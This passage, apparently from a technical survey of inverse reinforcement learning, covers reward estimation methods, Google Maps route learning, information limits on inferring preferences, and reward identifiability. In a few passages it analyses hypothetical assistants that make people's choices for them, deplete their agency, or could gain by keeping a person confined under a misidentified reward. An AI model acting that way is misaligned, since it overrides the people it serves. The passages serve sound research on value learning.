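Rust's nested fixed point algorithm runs both loops in full. For every guess at the costs, the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation, and the outer loop then moves to a guess that makes the record more probable. If the model is right, this maximum-likelihood estimate is as precise as an estimate from a large data set can be. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient of the choice probabilities is the same difference between observed and expected counts as in maximum-entropy IRL, so the two methods give the same answer. The drawback is computing time. The usual way to solve the inner problem needs only a few rounds, but the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states, so ten times as many states can mean a thousand times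 as much work.

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid the inner loop. If the person is already choosing well, the observer can get the solution to the decision problem from the person's choice frequencies instead of computing it. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the difference between two Q-values is the logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities. At the fork, the frequencies 0.9 and 0.1 give a difference of log 9 = 2.2. The longer walk to the library lowers its Q-value by 1, so the library itself is worth 3.2 more than the café. This one-line calculation gives the same answer as the maximum-entropy method.

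The saving matters more when there are later choices. Suppose the library path splits again halfway, leading to two reading rooms, and on the nine library days the person went to the front room six times and the back room three times. The soft value of the halfway point is the front room's Q-value minus log(6/9), which is 0.41 more than the Q-value alone. That 0.41 is the value of also having the back room available, and the observer can calculate it from the visit counts without knowing the value of either room. For a reward function with K features, the Hotz-Miller method solves only K + 1 sets of linear equations, once, before the search for the weights begins.

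The method loses precision because it treats noisy frequencies as the person's true probabilities. Had the person used the front room all nine times, the estimated probability of the back room would be zero, and its logarithm would be infinite. Large problems have many states that appear in the record only once or never. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed a compromise in 2002, in which the observer starts from the frequencies, estimates the reward, uses it to compute better choice probabilities and repeats. Rawat and Rust report that if these rounds converge, they reach the same estimate as the nested fixed point algorithm in less time, though more slowly than a single Hotz-Miller pass. They also cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that removes the inner loop by rewriting the Bellman equation, with reported speedups of up to a thousandfold.

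### Learning without the transition probabilities

All these methods need the transition probabilities, and most need a list of states. Neither is available for a robot that sees through a camera, or for a reader whose next state is an unread chapter. Deep-learning methods replace the list with neural networks and the probabilities with samples.

In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, one network controls the machine and another, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the person rather than the machine. The higher this estimate, the more reward the machine gets. Suppose the machine at the fork currently goes to the library with probability 0.27, while the person goes with probability 0.9. The best possible discriminator would estimate the probability that a library visit came from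 the person as 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.27) = 0.77, and that a café visit did as 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.73) = 0.12. The machine therefore gets more reward for going to the library and learns to go there more often.

Once the machine goes to the library 90 percent of the time, both figures are 0.5. The imitation is then perfect, but the discriminator no longer favours either place, so it doesn't show what the person likes. During training, its outputs depend on the environment as well as the person's aims. In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues showed how much this matters by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, after which the adversarial method failed completely. Their own version, adversarial IRL, splits the discriminator into a part for reward and a part for the value of future states. With the reward part, the robot learned a new way to crawl. Their proof that this split recovers the true reward,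 up to a constant, requires that the outcome of each action is certain and that reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust point out that economic problems rarely meet these conditions, since most actions there have a price.

Peter Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to readers of serial fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue reading. They allowed rewards to depend on actions but fixed the reward for leaving at zero, which gave the other rewards a reference point. Their networks took the chapter text as input. They used the fitted rewards to simulate pricing schemes and concluded that making the weaker episodes free could increase later purchases by readers who are willing to pay.

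Other methods combine sampling with the econometric approach. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025) keep the two stages of the Hotz-Miller method but estimate what follows each action directly from recorded transitions. Their estimator is less precise than the nested fixed point algorithm when the observer has a correct, simple formula for the transitions, but they expect it to do better when the transitions need a more complex formula.

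An observer who uses recorded transitions instead of transition probabilities still assumes that the person expected what actually happened. This assumption is false if, for example, the person wrongly thinks the library is shut, and a larger network would not help.

### Routes in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) modelled the world's roads as an MDP with 200 million states. They used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, all from a two-week period. Learning rewards was more practical than learning a policy, because a policy would need separate instructions for every destination. A reward for each stretch of road can be stored once, and an ordinary search algorithm can then find the best route between any two points.

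Maximum-entropy IRL was accurate on this problem but slow, because it considers every path to the destination. The new algorithm does this only for the first few steps and assumes that the driver then takes the single best route. With ten such steps, it trained 70 percent faster than the maximum-entropy method and was slightly more accurate. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing their options carefully nearby and approximating further ahead. Training the final model still took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines.

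The improvement of 16 to 24 percent in "route quality" refers only to how often the recommended route exactly matched the driver's route. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent, a relative gain of 16 percent. For mopeds and scooters, tested in a smaller set of cities, they rose from about 45 to 56 percent. The average overlap between recommended and driven routes improved much less, from 69 to 72 percent for cars. The gain over the next-best IRL method was only 0.4 percent for cars and 0.2 percent for two-wheelers.

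Comparing the models on car trips in the nine test cities shows where the improvement came from.

| How the model scores a road | Exact matches | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 65.7% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% | 69.7% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% | 69.6% |
| A separate learned number for each road segment | 49.3% | 71.0% |
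| Neural network plus the separate numbers | 50.3% | 70.9% |

Weights on features such as distance and road surface can plausibly represent drivers' preferences, but they account for less than half of the gain over the hand-tuned baseline. The rest came from separate rewards for individual road segments, which make up nearly all of the 360 million parameters. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the fitted model gave that segment a large positive reward. This improved the recommendations by correcting a mistake in the map, not by capturing a preference for that segment.

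The trips also came from people who were using navigation, so some of what the model learned as preference may be willingness to follow the suggested route. The study did not measure whether people were happier with the new routes. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect what users really want.

### What a good fit shows

A good fit on held-back trips shows that the model can predict similar trips, but there is always a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly without explaining it. Rawat and Rust construct one by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. At the fork, the reward is log 0.9 = −0.11 for setting off towards the library, log 0.1 = −2.30 for setting off towards the café, and zero for every later step. The soft value of every state is then zero, and the Boltzmann formula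 returns exactly 0.9 and 0.1.

This reward function and the earlier estimate of ℓ − c = 3.2 fit the ten days equally well, but their predictions differ once the detour puts the library four steps away. This reward function has no penalty for walking, so it still predicts the library 90 percent of the time, while the earlier estimate predicts it 55 percent of the time.

Several reward functions can fit the recorded behaviour equally well, so every method needs a rule for choosing one. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, find no general agreement on what the rule should be. The linear programme favours rewards that put a wide gap in value between the observed actions and the alternatives, while adversarial IRL often uses rewards that depend only on the state. Shehab and colleagues consider rewards that vary over time and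 choose the explanation in which the reward changes the fewest times. These rules may be sensible, but they reflect the preferences of the observer rather than those of the person being observed.

Predicting behaviour under changed conditions is a harder test, and some models have passed it. Rawat and Rust cite two field experiments, one of them in the study of serial fiction, in which researchers fitted a model to the control group and accurately predicted the treatment group's response. The logarithm recipe would fail such a test whenever the treatment changed people's behaviour. Passing it is good evidence that a model captures the trade-offs people make, at least for changes like those in the experiment.

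## Why actions are informative only while people can still act

These methods can fit a reward function to almost any record of actions, including that of a person who had no choice. Suppose a landslide blocks the path to the café, so the person at the fork can only go to the library, and they go there ten days in a row. An observer who hasn't heard about the landslide becomes almost certain of L, the hypothesis that the person prefers the library, even though someone who preferred the café would have left the same record.

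### When an action carries information

An action is evidence about a reward function only if it is more likely under some candidates than under others. This requires five things:

- The person has at least two actions open to them.
- The actions lead to different outcomes, which the candidate reward functions value differently.
- The person knows where the actions lead.
- What the person wants affects what they choose.
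- The observer sees the choice.

Mutual information measures the combined effect of all five. If R is the unknown reward function and A is the action, then

I(R; A) = H(R) − H(R | A).

H(R) is the entropy of the observer's belief before the action, and H(R | A) is the average entropy after it. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, so an observer who thinks two hypotheses are equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is zero exactly when each action has the same probability under every candidate reward function.

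At the fork with β = 1, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The observer starts at even odds between L and C, with 1 bit of uncertainty.
2. With probability 0.39 the person goes to the library. Belief in L rises to 0.94, which leaves 0.33 bits.
3. With probability 0.61 the person goes to the café. Belief in C rises to 0.78, which leaves 0.76 bits.
4. On average 0.39 × 0.33 + 0.61 × 0.76 = 0.59 bits remain, so one choice carries 0.41 bits.

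Changing one condition at a time shows how much each matters.

| What changes at the fork | Chance of the library path under L | Chance under C | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| A landslide blocks the café path | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The library path now leads to the café, in two steps | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| The person has no idea which path leads where | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
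| The person wrongly thinks the library is shut | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| The person tosses a coin (β = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The observer's camera confuses the paths one time in five | 0.64 (as recorded) | 0.23 (as recorded) | 0.13 |

When both paths lead to the café, the person still takes the shorter one more often. That could be evidence of how much they dislike walking, but not of whether they prefer books or coffee.

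A choice between two options also reveals little if one of them is terrible. Suppose the café path is open but flooded, and wading through subtracts 10 from its value. The person then almost always goes to the library under either hypothesis, so the choice carries less than a thousandth of a bit of information about which hypothesis is true. Handing over a wallet at gunpoint is similarly uninformative.

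The person's beliefs about what they can do matter more than what they can actually do. If they haven't heard about the landslide and set off for the café, that first step still provides the full 0.41 bits, even though they will have to turn back. Once they learn that the path is blocked and stop trying, their actions no longer provide this evidence.

### How the evidence runs out

Each additional choice adds information, but less than the one before. If each day's choice is independent given what the person wants, the second day adds 0.23 bits to the first day's 0.41, and ten days together provide at least 0.97 bits. But if the landslide comes after the first day, an average of 0.59 bits of uncertainty remains permanently. An observer who saw a café visit that day and knows about the landslide will still assign C a probability of 0.78 a year later.

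After a landslide, a person's actions stop giving evidence about one of their preferences, but other events can end the evidence about all of them. The extreme case in an MDP is a trap state, which no action leads out of. If reward depends only on the state, every action in the trap has the same Q-value whatever the person wants, so their actions there are uninformative about their objectives.

A choice that closes off others can be very informative. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, mention a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer options for holidays. That decision reveals a lot about what the family wants, more than where they go on holiday afterwards.

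An assistant can stop receiving evidence about a person's objective without destroying anything, simply by making the person's choices for them. Suppose a machine carries the person to the café every morning because the café has the higher average value under its two hypotheses. The person no longer chooses, so the two hypotheses remain equally likely given the machine's evidence. If L is true, the person gets 0 a day instead of the 1 they would get from the library, and the machine can't learn this unless it lets them choose on some mornings.

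Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that assistants built to do what people intend will tend to remove options from consideration until one is left. They worry about people losing control of their future, but an observer would also lose evidence about people's objectives. Their conceptual argument and simple simulations don't establish how often this would happen in practice.

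In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured a milder effect in simulated grid worlds. An assistant moved boxes to help one user while a bystander pursued their own goals. In 27 to 96 percent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions, the bystander's actions had less influence on future states than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. These percentages include any loss of influence, however small. In the clearest cases, different actions by the bystander led to the same future state, so an observer who saw only the results couldn't have inferred the bystander's goal.

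Some kinds of help remove little evidence about a person's objectives. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that completes text only where the continuation is highly predictable to a language model, and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer. An observer would have learned little about the programmer's objectives from watching them type the predictable parts.

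Actions can also leave out evidence about places that a person was free to visit but never did. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives the example of an expert who goes straight to the nearer of two highly rewarding places. A robot watching the expert has trouble inferring that the other place is just as good. Someone trying to teach the robot would visit both. Most people aren't teaching anyone when they go about their day, and their usual routes reveal little about how far they would go to reach a hospital.

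### How influence limits what an observer can learn

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure of a person's ability to act. It is the largest mutual information between actions and future states that any way of choosing actions could produce. Empowerment is 1 bit at the open fork, because the person can pick either of two destinations, and 0 when the café path is blocked.

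Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that empowerment limits what an observer can learn about a person's goal from the states they pass through:

information about the goal ≤ information flowing from actions to states ≤ empowerment.

At the fork, these three quantities are 0.41, 0.96 and 1 bit. The first two differ by 0.56 bits before rounding because the person's choices are partly random, and would be even to an observer who knew what they wanted.

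For the first inequality, Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors use directed information, which counts at each step only how much the actions so far help to predict the next state. The inequality resembles the data-processing inequality, which says that no step in a chain can add information about where the chain began. However, the goal, the actions and the states don't form a simple chain, because people react to what has happened so far.

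They also prove a lower limit for people who tend to get what they want. If L and C are the goals of reaching the library and the café, the person reaches their goal 84 percent of the time on average, so an observer who guesses the goal from the destination is right just as often. That accuracy alone guarantees at least 0.37 bits of information about the goal.

Even when a person has plenty of influence, their goal can stay hidden because different goals may lead to the same behaviour, or different behaviours may lead to the same states. If a hundred goals produce only two observable behaviours, an observer can learn at most 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random one-step situations with five equally likely goals, which gives 2.32 bits of uncertainty. On average, the observer learned 0.50 bits. Another 1.69 bits stayed hidden because the results of actions were partly random,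 and 0.14 because two goals led to the same action. These proportions depend on how the researchers generated the situations.

### The bound from what the person can still gain

Myers and colleagues link the information in a person's actions to the reward that the person can obtain. They measure empowerment under the person's actual behaviour instead of taking the maximum, and they make these assumptions:

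- The person is Boltzmann-rational with rationality coefficient β.
- The possible reward functions are evenly spread, so no state is more likely to matter than any other.
- The person can eventually reach every state.
- The discount factor γ is close to 1, so the distant future counts.

With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and information in natural units (1 nat is 1.44 bits), their argument gives

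empowerment ≤ information in future actions about the reward ≤ (β/e × value)²,

where e is 2.718 and the value is the reward that the person can expect from now on. The proof has four steps.

1. The information in an action about the reward is the entropy of the action for an observer who doesn't know the reward, minus its entropy for an observer who does. With k possible actions, the first entropy is at most log k.
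2. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses almost at random when the options differ little in value. If every Q-value lies between 0 and V, the second entropy is at least log k − (βV/e)². The action therefore carries at most (βV/e)² nats about the reward.
3. The proof treats a run of future actions as one large choice and applies the same reasoning to it.
4. If every state stays within reach, where the person is in the distant future depends on their general way of behaving and not on any single early step. Since the reward determines that way of behaving, early actions can't carry more information about the distant future than they do about the reward.

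When V is close to zero, the person has almost nothing left to gain or lose by choosing differently, so an observer can learn almost nothing from their choices. But a high V doesn't guarantee that choices are informative. If an assistant provides everything a person wants, whatever they do, V is high but an observer learns nothing from their choices.

The published bound uses the average value the person obtains, whereas the second step uses the largest value available. Outside the theorem's assumptions, using the average can make the limit too low. For example, a person with β = 1 might make a single choice between options worth 1 and 0, and be equally likely to prefer either. The choice carries 0.11 nats of information about which option the person prefers. The average value of 0.73 gives a limit of 0.07 nats, which is too low, while the largest value of 1 gives a limit of 0.14 nats.

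Without reachability, the fourth step fails. Suppose a person with β close to 0 faces two one-way doors, picks one almost at random, and spends the rest of their life behind it. That choice carries 0.69 nats of information about their future and almost none about what they want, so empowerment is far larger than the bound allows. The first two steps still hold, so nobody learns anything from a person in a trap state. But the theorem linking empowerment to reward doesn't cover irreversible losses, because it assumes there are none.

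Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that influence and reward can diverge widely when a few states matter much more than the rest. In their example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. One machine blocks the way to all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to them. The person has 9 bits of empowerment, but their actions reveal nothing about their goal. A second machine freezes the switches and lets the person pursue the goals, which gives only 3.7 bits of empowerment but reveals the goal completely. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, likewise criticise empowerment for leaving out whether people attain their goals and how limited their rationality is.

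### Traces of earlier choices

An observer can learn from a person's action without being present for it. If one line of footprints in the snow leads from the fork to the library, someone who arrives an hour later learns as much as someone who watched. But if the snow fell after the walk, there are no footprints, and the late arrival learns nothing.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm. A robot observes a single state of a room where a person, Alice, has been acting for some time. For each candidate reward function, the algorithm considers every past that could have led to that state, weighted by how likely Alice would have been to act that way under the maximum causal entropy model. It then searches for the reward function that makes the observed state most probable.

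In one test, Alice tells the robot to go to a door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. She has been walking around the room without breaking the vase, so the robot infers that she cares about it and goes round it. In another, the robot has no instructions but sees two apples in a basket near some apple trees, and starts picking apples. In a third, one of two batteries is gone and a toy train is still running. The robot infers that Alice wants the train to run and puts in the last battery, whereas methods that penalise every change to the room penalise using the battery.

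The method misses the same kinds of preferences as direct observation. When the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, the robot gave it almost no weight and broke it. This problem went away when the robot didn't know where Alice had started, because the algorithm then also considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase. The robot's conclusions also depend on how long it thinks Alice has been there. Picking two apples suggests that she wants apples if she has been there for a few steps, but that she hardly cares about them if she has been there for a hundred. Shah and colleagues add that people want oxygen in the air, but no trace of human action would reveal this because nobody had to put it there.

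These tests used small grid worlds, and the robot was given a complete model of how each one worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used learned models instead. Given a single state produced by a skilled policy, its algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in a simulated robot.

An observer can keep learning about a person's objectives after the person has lost the ability to act, but only from choices the person made earlier. That evidence is limited, and a helpful machine may erase it. Once a robot has tidied the room, the position of the shoes by the door partly reflects the robot's actions.

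### Speech, silence and the set of options

A person who can't leave the house can still say where they would like to go. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats speech and many other kinds of feedback as choices from a set. The observer specifies which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to, then applies the Boltzmann formula to the rewards of those behaviours.

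| What the person does | What they choose from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories | The trajectory they prefer |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory they could have shown | The trajectory they show |
| Switches the robot off, or doesn't | Switching off and doing nothing | The robot stopping there, or carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they could have given | Any trajectory that fits the instruction |
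| Leaves a room in some state | Every state they could have left it in | Any past that ends in that state |

The other instructions a person could have given help a robot interpret the one it received. If a person tells a robot not to go into the water, it can obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, which makes it more likely that they want it to go round the water.

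Speech has to meet the same conditions as other actions to be informative about a person's objectives. If nobody will act on the answer, someone who speaks only to get results has no reason to give one answer over another, though many people will answer honestly anyway.

Doing nothing is also evidence, provided the person could have acted. Dragan describes a self-driving car that edges towards the next lane to find out whether the driver there is attentive. An attentive driver brakes, while a distracted one carries on. Carrying on is informative because the driver could have braked.

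Suppose the machine that carries the person to the café will go to the library instead if they ask, and that asking takes no effort. The person now faces the same choice as at the fork, so a silent morning raises the machine's probability for C from 0.50 to 0.78. But a sleeping person is silent under either hypothesis, so their silence should not change that probability. If the machine doesn't detect that they are asleep, it multiplies the odds in favour of C by 3.5 each silent morning. After five mornings with no evidence, it gives C a probability of 0.998.

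### When the observer gets the options wrong

Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who has to guess a person's options may guess wrong. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. The shop also has a cheaper, fuller bag in dull packaging. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

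To find out which mistakes do the most harm, Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across grids with patches of lava. The robot assumed a different set of routes from the one the person had. They measured regret as the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true set, averaged over 24 cases of each kind.

| The set the robot assumed | Was the best route open to the person? | Average regret |
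|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some routes missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Some routes missing, some added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so most errors made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In these cases, all of the person's routes are bad and they take the least bad one. The robot wrongly believes that they could have taken shorter routes with less lava, so it concludes that they like lava and long walks when they actually dislike both.

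When the best route was open, a robot that assumed the person had too many options did slightly better than one that knew the right set. The first robot infers that the person rejected routes they never considered. Since those routes really were worse, this mistake makes the robot more confident in a correct conclusion. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large set of options.

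This advice is less useful when someone has lost the option they wanted most. At the blocked fork, the person can only go to the library, but the observer assumes they could also go to the café. If the person prefers coffee, one walk to the library raises the observer's probability for the wrong hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.94, and every further walk makes the error worse. An observer who sees someone do something supposedly impossible knows that the assumed set of options is wrong. Walks to the library are consistent with the assumed set, so the observer has to check the path or ask the person whether they had a choice.

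## Why several objectives fit the same behaviour

Suppose both paths at the fork are open, and the observer has the right behavioural model and an endless record of the person's choices. The observer then knows the exact probability of every action in every state, but still can't work out the reward function. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers, one too few for each state. Rawat and Rust explain that choice probabilities determine the differences between the Q-values in a state but not their level.

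A reward function is identified if it is the only one that fits unlimited data on a person's behaviour. If several fit, it is only partially identified. The set of candidates is large even when the observer knows exactly how the person's objective leads to their choices, and it would be larger if the person were irrational in unknown ways.

### Constants and scale

Choices can't reveal a constant added to every reward, because someone who receives an extra 2 at every moment, whatever they do, has no reason to act differently. This holds only if the total extra reward doesn't depend on their choices. If the observer adds 2 to each step of the walk from the fork and nothing afterwards, the library's net value under hypothesis L rises from 1 to 5 and the café's only from 0 to 2, because the walk to the library has more steps.

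Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting in dollars or in cents. But the scale affects the behaviour of a person who makes mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that an observer who knows β can infer the scale from a Boltzmann-rational person's choices. If β is unknown, the observer learns only β times the reward.

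An imperfect person can therefore reveal more about their objective than a perfect one. If someone always goes to the library, an observer can infer only that it is worth at least 1 more to them than the café. If they go there 73 percent of the time and β = 1, the observer can infer that it is worth exactly 2 more. The extra precision comes from the assumed formula for mistakes. Skalse and colleagues point out that with many other kinds of noise, an observer could not tell how much better one option is than another.

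### Potential shaping

Rewards can also change by different amounts in different states without affecting behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell described such changes in 1999 under the name of potential-based reward shaping. Take any function h that gives a number for each state, and let

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s),

where E is the average over the possible next states s′. The person gets a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving. If the process has an end state, h must be zero there, because nobody leaves it to pay the bonus back.

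To prove that behaviour stays the same, let Q and V solve the soft Bellman equation for r, and try Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − h(s) as a solution for r′.

1. Subtracting h(s) from every Q-value in a state lowers their soft maximum by h(s), so V′(s) = V(s) − h(s).
2. With r′ and V′, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation becomes r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s) + γE[V(s′) − h(s′)].
3. The h(s′) terms cancel. What remains is r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − h(s), which equals Q(s, a) − h(s), or Q′(s, a).

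So Q′ is the only solution to the equation for r′. All the Q-values in a state have moved by the same amount, so every action keeps its probability. An ordinary maximum also falls by h(s), so the proof covers both optimal and Boltzmann-rational people.

Under the maximum causal entropy model, with rewards that depend on the state and action, only reward functions related by shaping fit the same behaviour. If r and r′ give the same policy, then Q − V and Q′ − V′ both equal (1/β) log π. Setting h = V − V′ and subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives the shaping formula again. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) characterises the whole set this way. For any assignment of values to states, exactly one reward function fits the behaviour and produces those values.

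The set includes some familiar members. If γ is below 1, setting h to −c/(1 − γ) everywhere adds the constant c to every reward. Setting h = V and β = 1 gives the logarithm recipe that fits any behaviour.

### The same choices, a different prediction

Suppose L is true, γ = 1, and the person takes a bus home from either place with no effort. Let h be 5 at the café and 0 elsewhere. The altered reward function then adds 5 for entering the café and subtracts 5 for leaving it.

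| Reward function | Library | Café, if the person leaves afterwards | Café, if the day ends there |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | −2 + 3 = 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| Altered | −2 + 3 = 1 | −1 + 1 + 5 − 5 = 0 | −1 + 1 + 5 = 5 |

As long as everyone leaves the café, no record can distinguish these two reward functions. Suppose the café then starts letting rooms, and anyone who goes there stays for the rest of the day. The altered reward function now gives 5 for the café and 1 for the library, while the true one still gives 0 for the café and 1 for the library. With β = 1, the person will go to the library 73 percent of the time, but the altered reward function predicts 2 percent. A machine acting on the altered reward function could also gain 5 by preventing the person from leaving the café.

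Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do. Skalse and Abate prove that if the person is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, all the fitting reward functions rank every policy in the same order in the environment where the observer collected the record. A machine that plans there can safely use any of them. If the person is perfectly optimal, the rankings may differ. For example, someone who always goes to the library never shows whether they would prefer the café or a park when the library is shut.

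Skalse and Abate find no guarantee if the transition probabilities change even slightly. Suppose the person finds a free desk on half of their visits to the library and values each visit at 3 whether or not a desk is free. A reward function that assigns 103 when a desk is free and −97 when none is has the same average, so it fits the same behaviour. If the chance of a free desk drops to 49 percent, the average falls to 1, and this reward function wrongly predicts that the person will usually go to the café. With more extreme rewards, an even smaller change would cause the same error. Skalse and colleagues note that this source of ambiguity disappears if rewards can't depend on the next state, though shaping remains possible.

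A different discount factor causes a similar problem. If γ falls from 1 to 0.9, the 10 subtracted on leaving the café counts as only 9, so it no longer cancels the bonus of 10 for entering. The remaining 1 makes the café look better than the library, whose Q-value is now 0.8.

### Knowing the reward of one action

One remedy is to find an action in every state whose reward the observer already knows. This supplies the missing number for each state. With β = 1 and a known action a₀, the observer can recover everything else in three steps:

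1. Solve V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γE[V(s′)] − log π(a₀ | s), which is one linear equation per state.
2. Calculate the other Q-values from Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a | s).
3. Subtract γE[V(s′)] from each Q-value to get the reward.

Suppose the fork also has a bench where the person can spend the day, and the observer knows that a day there is worth 0. Under L, the person goes to the library 58 percent of the time and chooses the café and the bench 21 percent of the time each. The café walk is therefore worth the same as the bench, and the library walk is worth log(0.58/0.21) = 1 more. Each step subtracts 1, so the library, two steps away, is worth 3, and the café, one step away, is worth 1. Without the bench, the observer would have learned only that the library is worth 2 more than the café.

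Rawat and Rust call the assumption of a known reward "far from innocuous". Suppose the person values the bench at 1, but the observer assumes 0. The observer concludes that the library is worth 2 and the café 0. These figures reproduce the person's choices perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the record. The mistake matters once someone opens a one-step path from the café to the library. To the person, visiting both places is worth 2 and visiting the library alone is worth 1, so they will make the combined trip 2.7 times as often as the direct one. The observer values the two trips equally and predicts that they will be equally common.

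The assumption is more plausible when the known action is leaving for good, as in the study of serial fiction readers. Rawat and Rust also report an alternative from van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in which the observer knows a policy whose average reward is zero in every state. This alternative requires just as much outside knowledge, because choices alone can't confirm that the average is zero.

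### Watching the person in more than one environment

An observer who doesn't know any of the rewards can look for a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments reveal the reward function up to a constant, provided it is the same in both. For every state and action, the behaviour in each environment gives an expression for the same reward, so the two must agree:

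V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] + (1/β) log π₁(a | s) = V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)] + (1/β) log π₂(a | s).

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two environments, and the unknowns are the values V₁ and V₂. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets "sufficiently different" to mean that no shaping fits both environments, apart from trivial cases such as a constant.

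The café with rooms is a second environment of this kind. If the person still goes to the library 73 percent of the time, the observer can reject the altered reward function and any other bonus for being at the café. But even two very different environments can leave part of the reward function undetermined. People leave the library in both of these environments, so the observer could not detect a bonus for being there that is subtracted on leaving.

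Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether two environments differ enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. With n states and k actions, there are nk linear equations for 2n unknown values. A constant always remains free, so the rest can be determined if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. Two versions of a 100-square grid, in which moves went astray with different probabilities, also passed the test, and the researchers recovered the reward function up to a constant.

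The test needs accurate transition probabilities, since small errors can change the rank of a matrix. It also assumes the person has adapted fully to both environments.

Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can't fully identify a person's objective from any number of environments if part of the state, such as the weather, changes in a way that nothing else affects. This holds even if the way it changes differs between environments. Suppose a person enjoys every sunny day more than every rainy one by the same amount, wherever they go. Their choices can't affect the weather, so they don't reveal this preference. An observer could learn about it only where people can influence how much sun they get, for instance by moving to another town.

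### Comparing people who plan differently

Two people can also take the place of two environments. Cao and colleagues show that the choices of people with the same reward function but different discount factors can reveal it up to a constant. Suppose one person at the fork has γ = 1 and goes to the library 73 percent of the time, while another has γ = 0.5 and goes there half the time. If ℓ and c are the worth of the library and the café, and β = 1 for both people, the choice probabilities give two equations:

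- From the first person, (ℓ − 2) − (c − 1) = 1.
- From the second person, (−1 + 0.5(ℓ − 1)) − (c − 1) = 0.

The only solution is ℓ = 3 and c = 1. The second person gives less weight to the library because it comes later, and the observer can infer the library's value from the size of this effect. The answer has no free constant because the observer already knows the reward for each step.

Rolland and colleagues find that this method requires actions that differ enough in where they lead. The two people must also want the same things, which is a harder requirement to meet. If the second person is just as patient as the first but likes the library less, the calculation would be wrong. The observer also has to know both discount factors, although Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues in which the behaviour of people with different planning horizons reveals their discount factors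 as well as their rewards.

### Experiments designed by the observer

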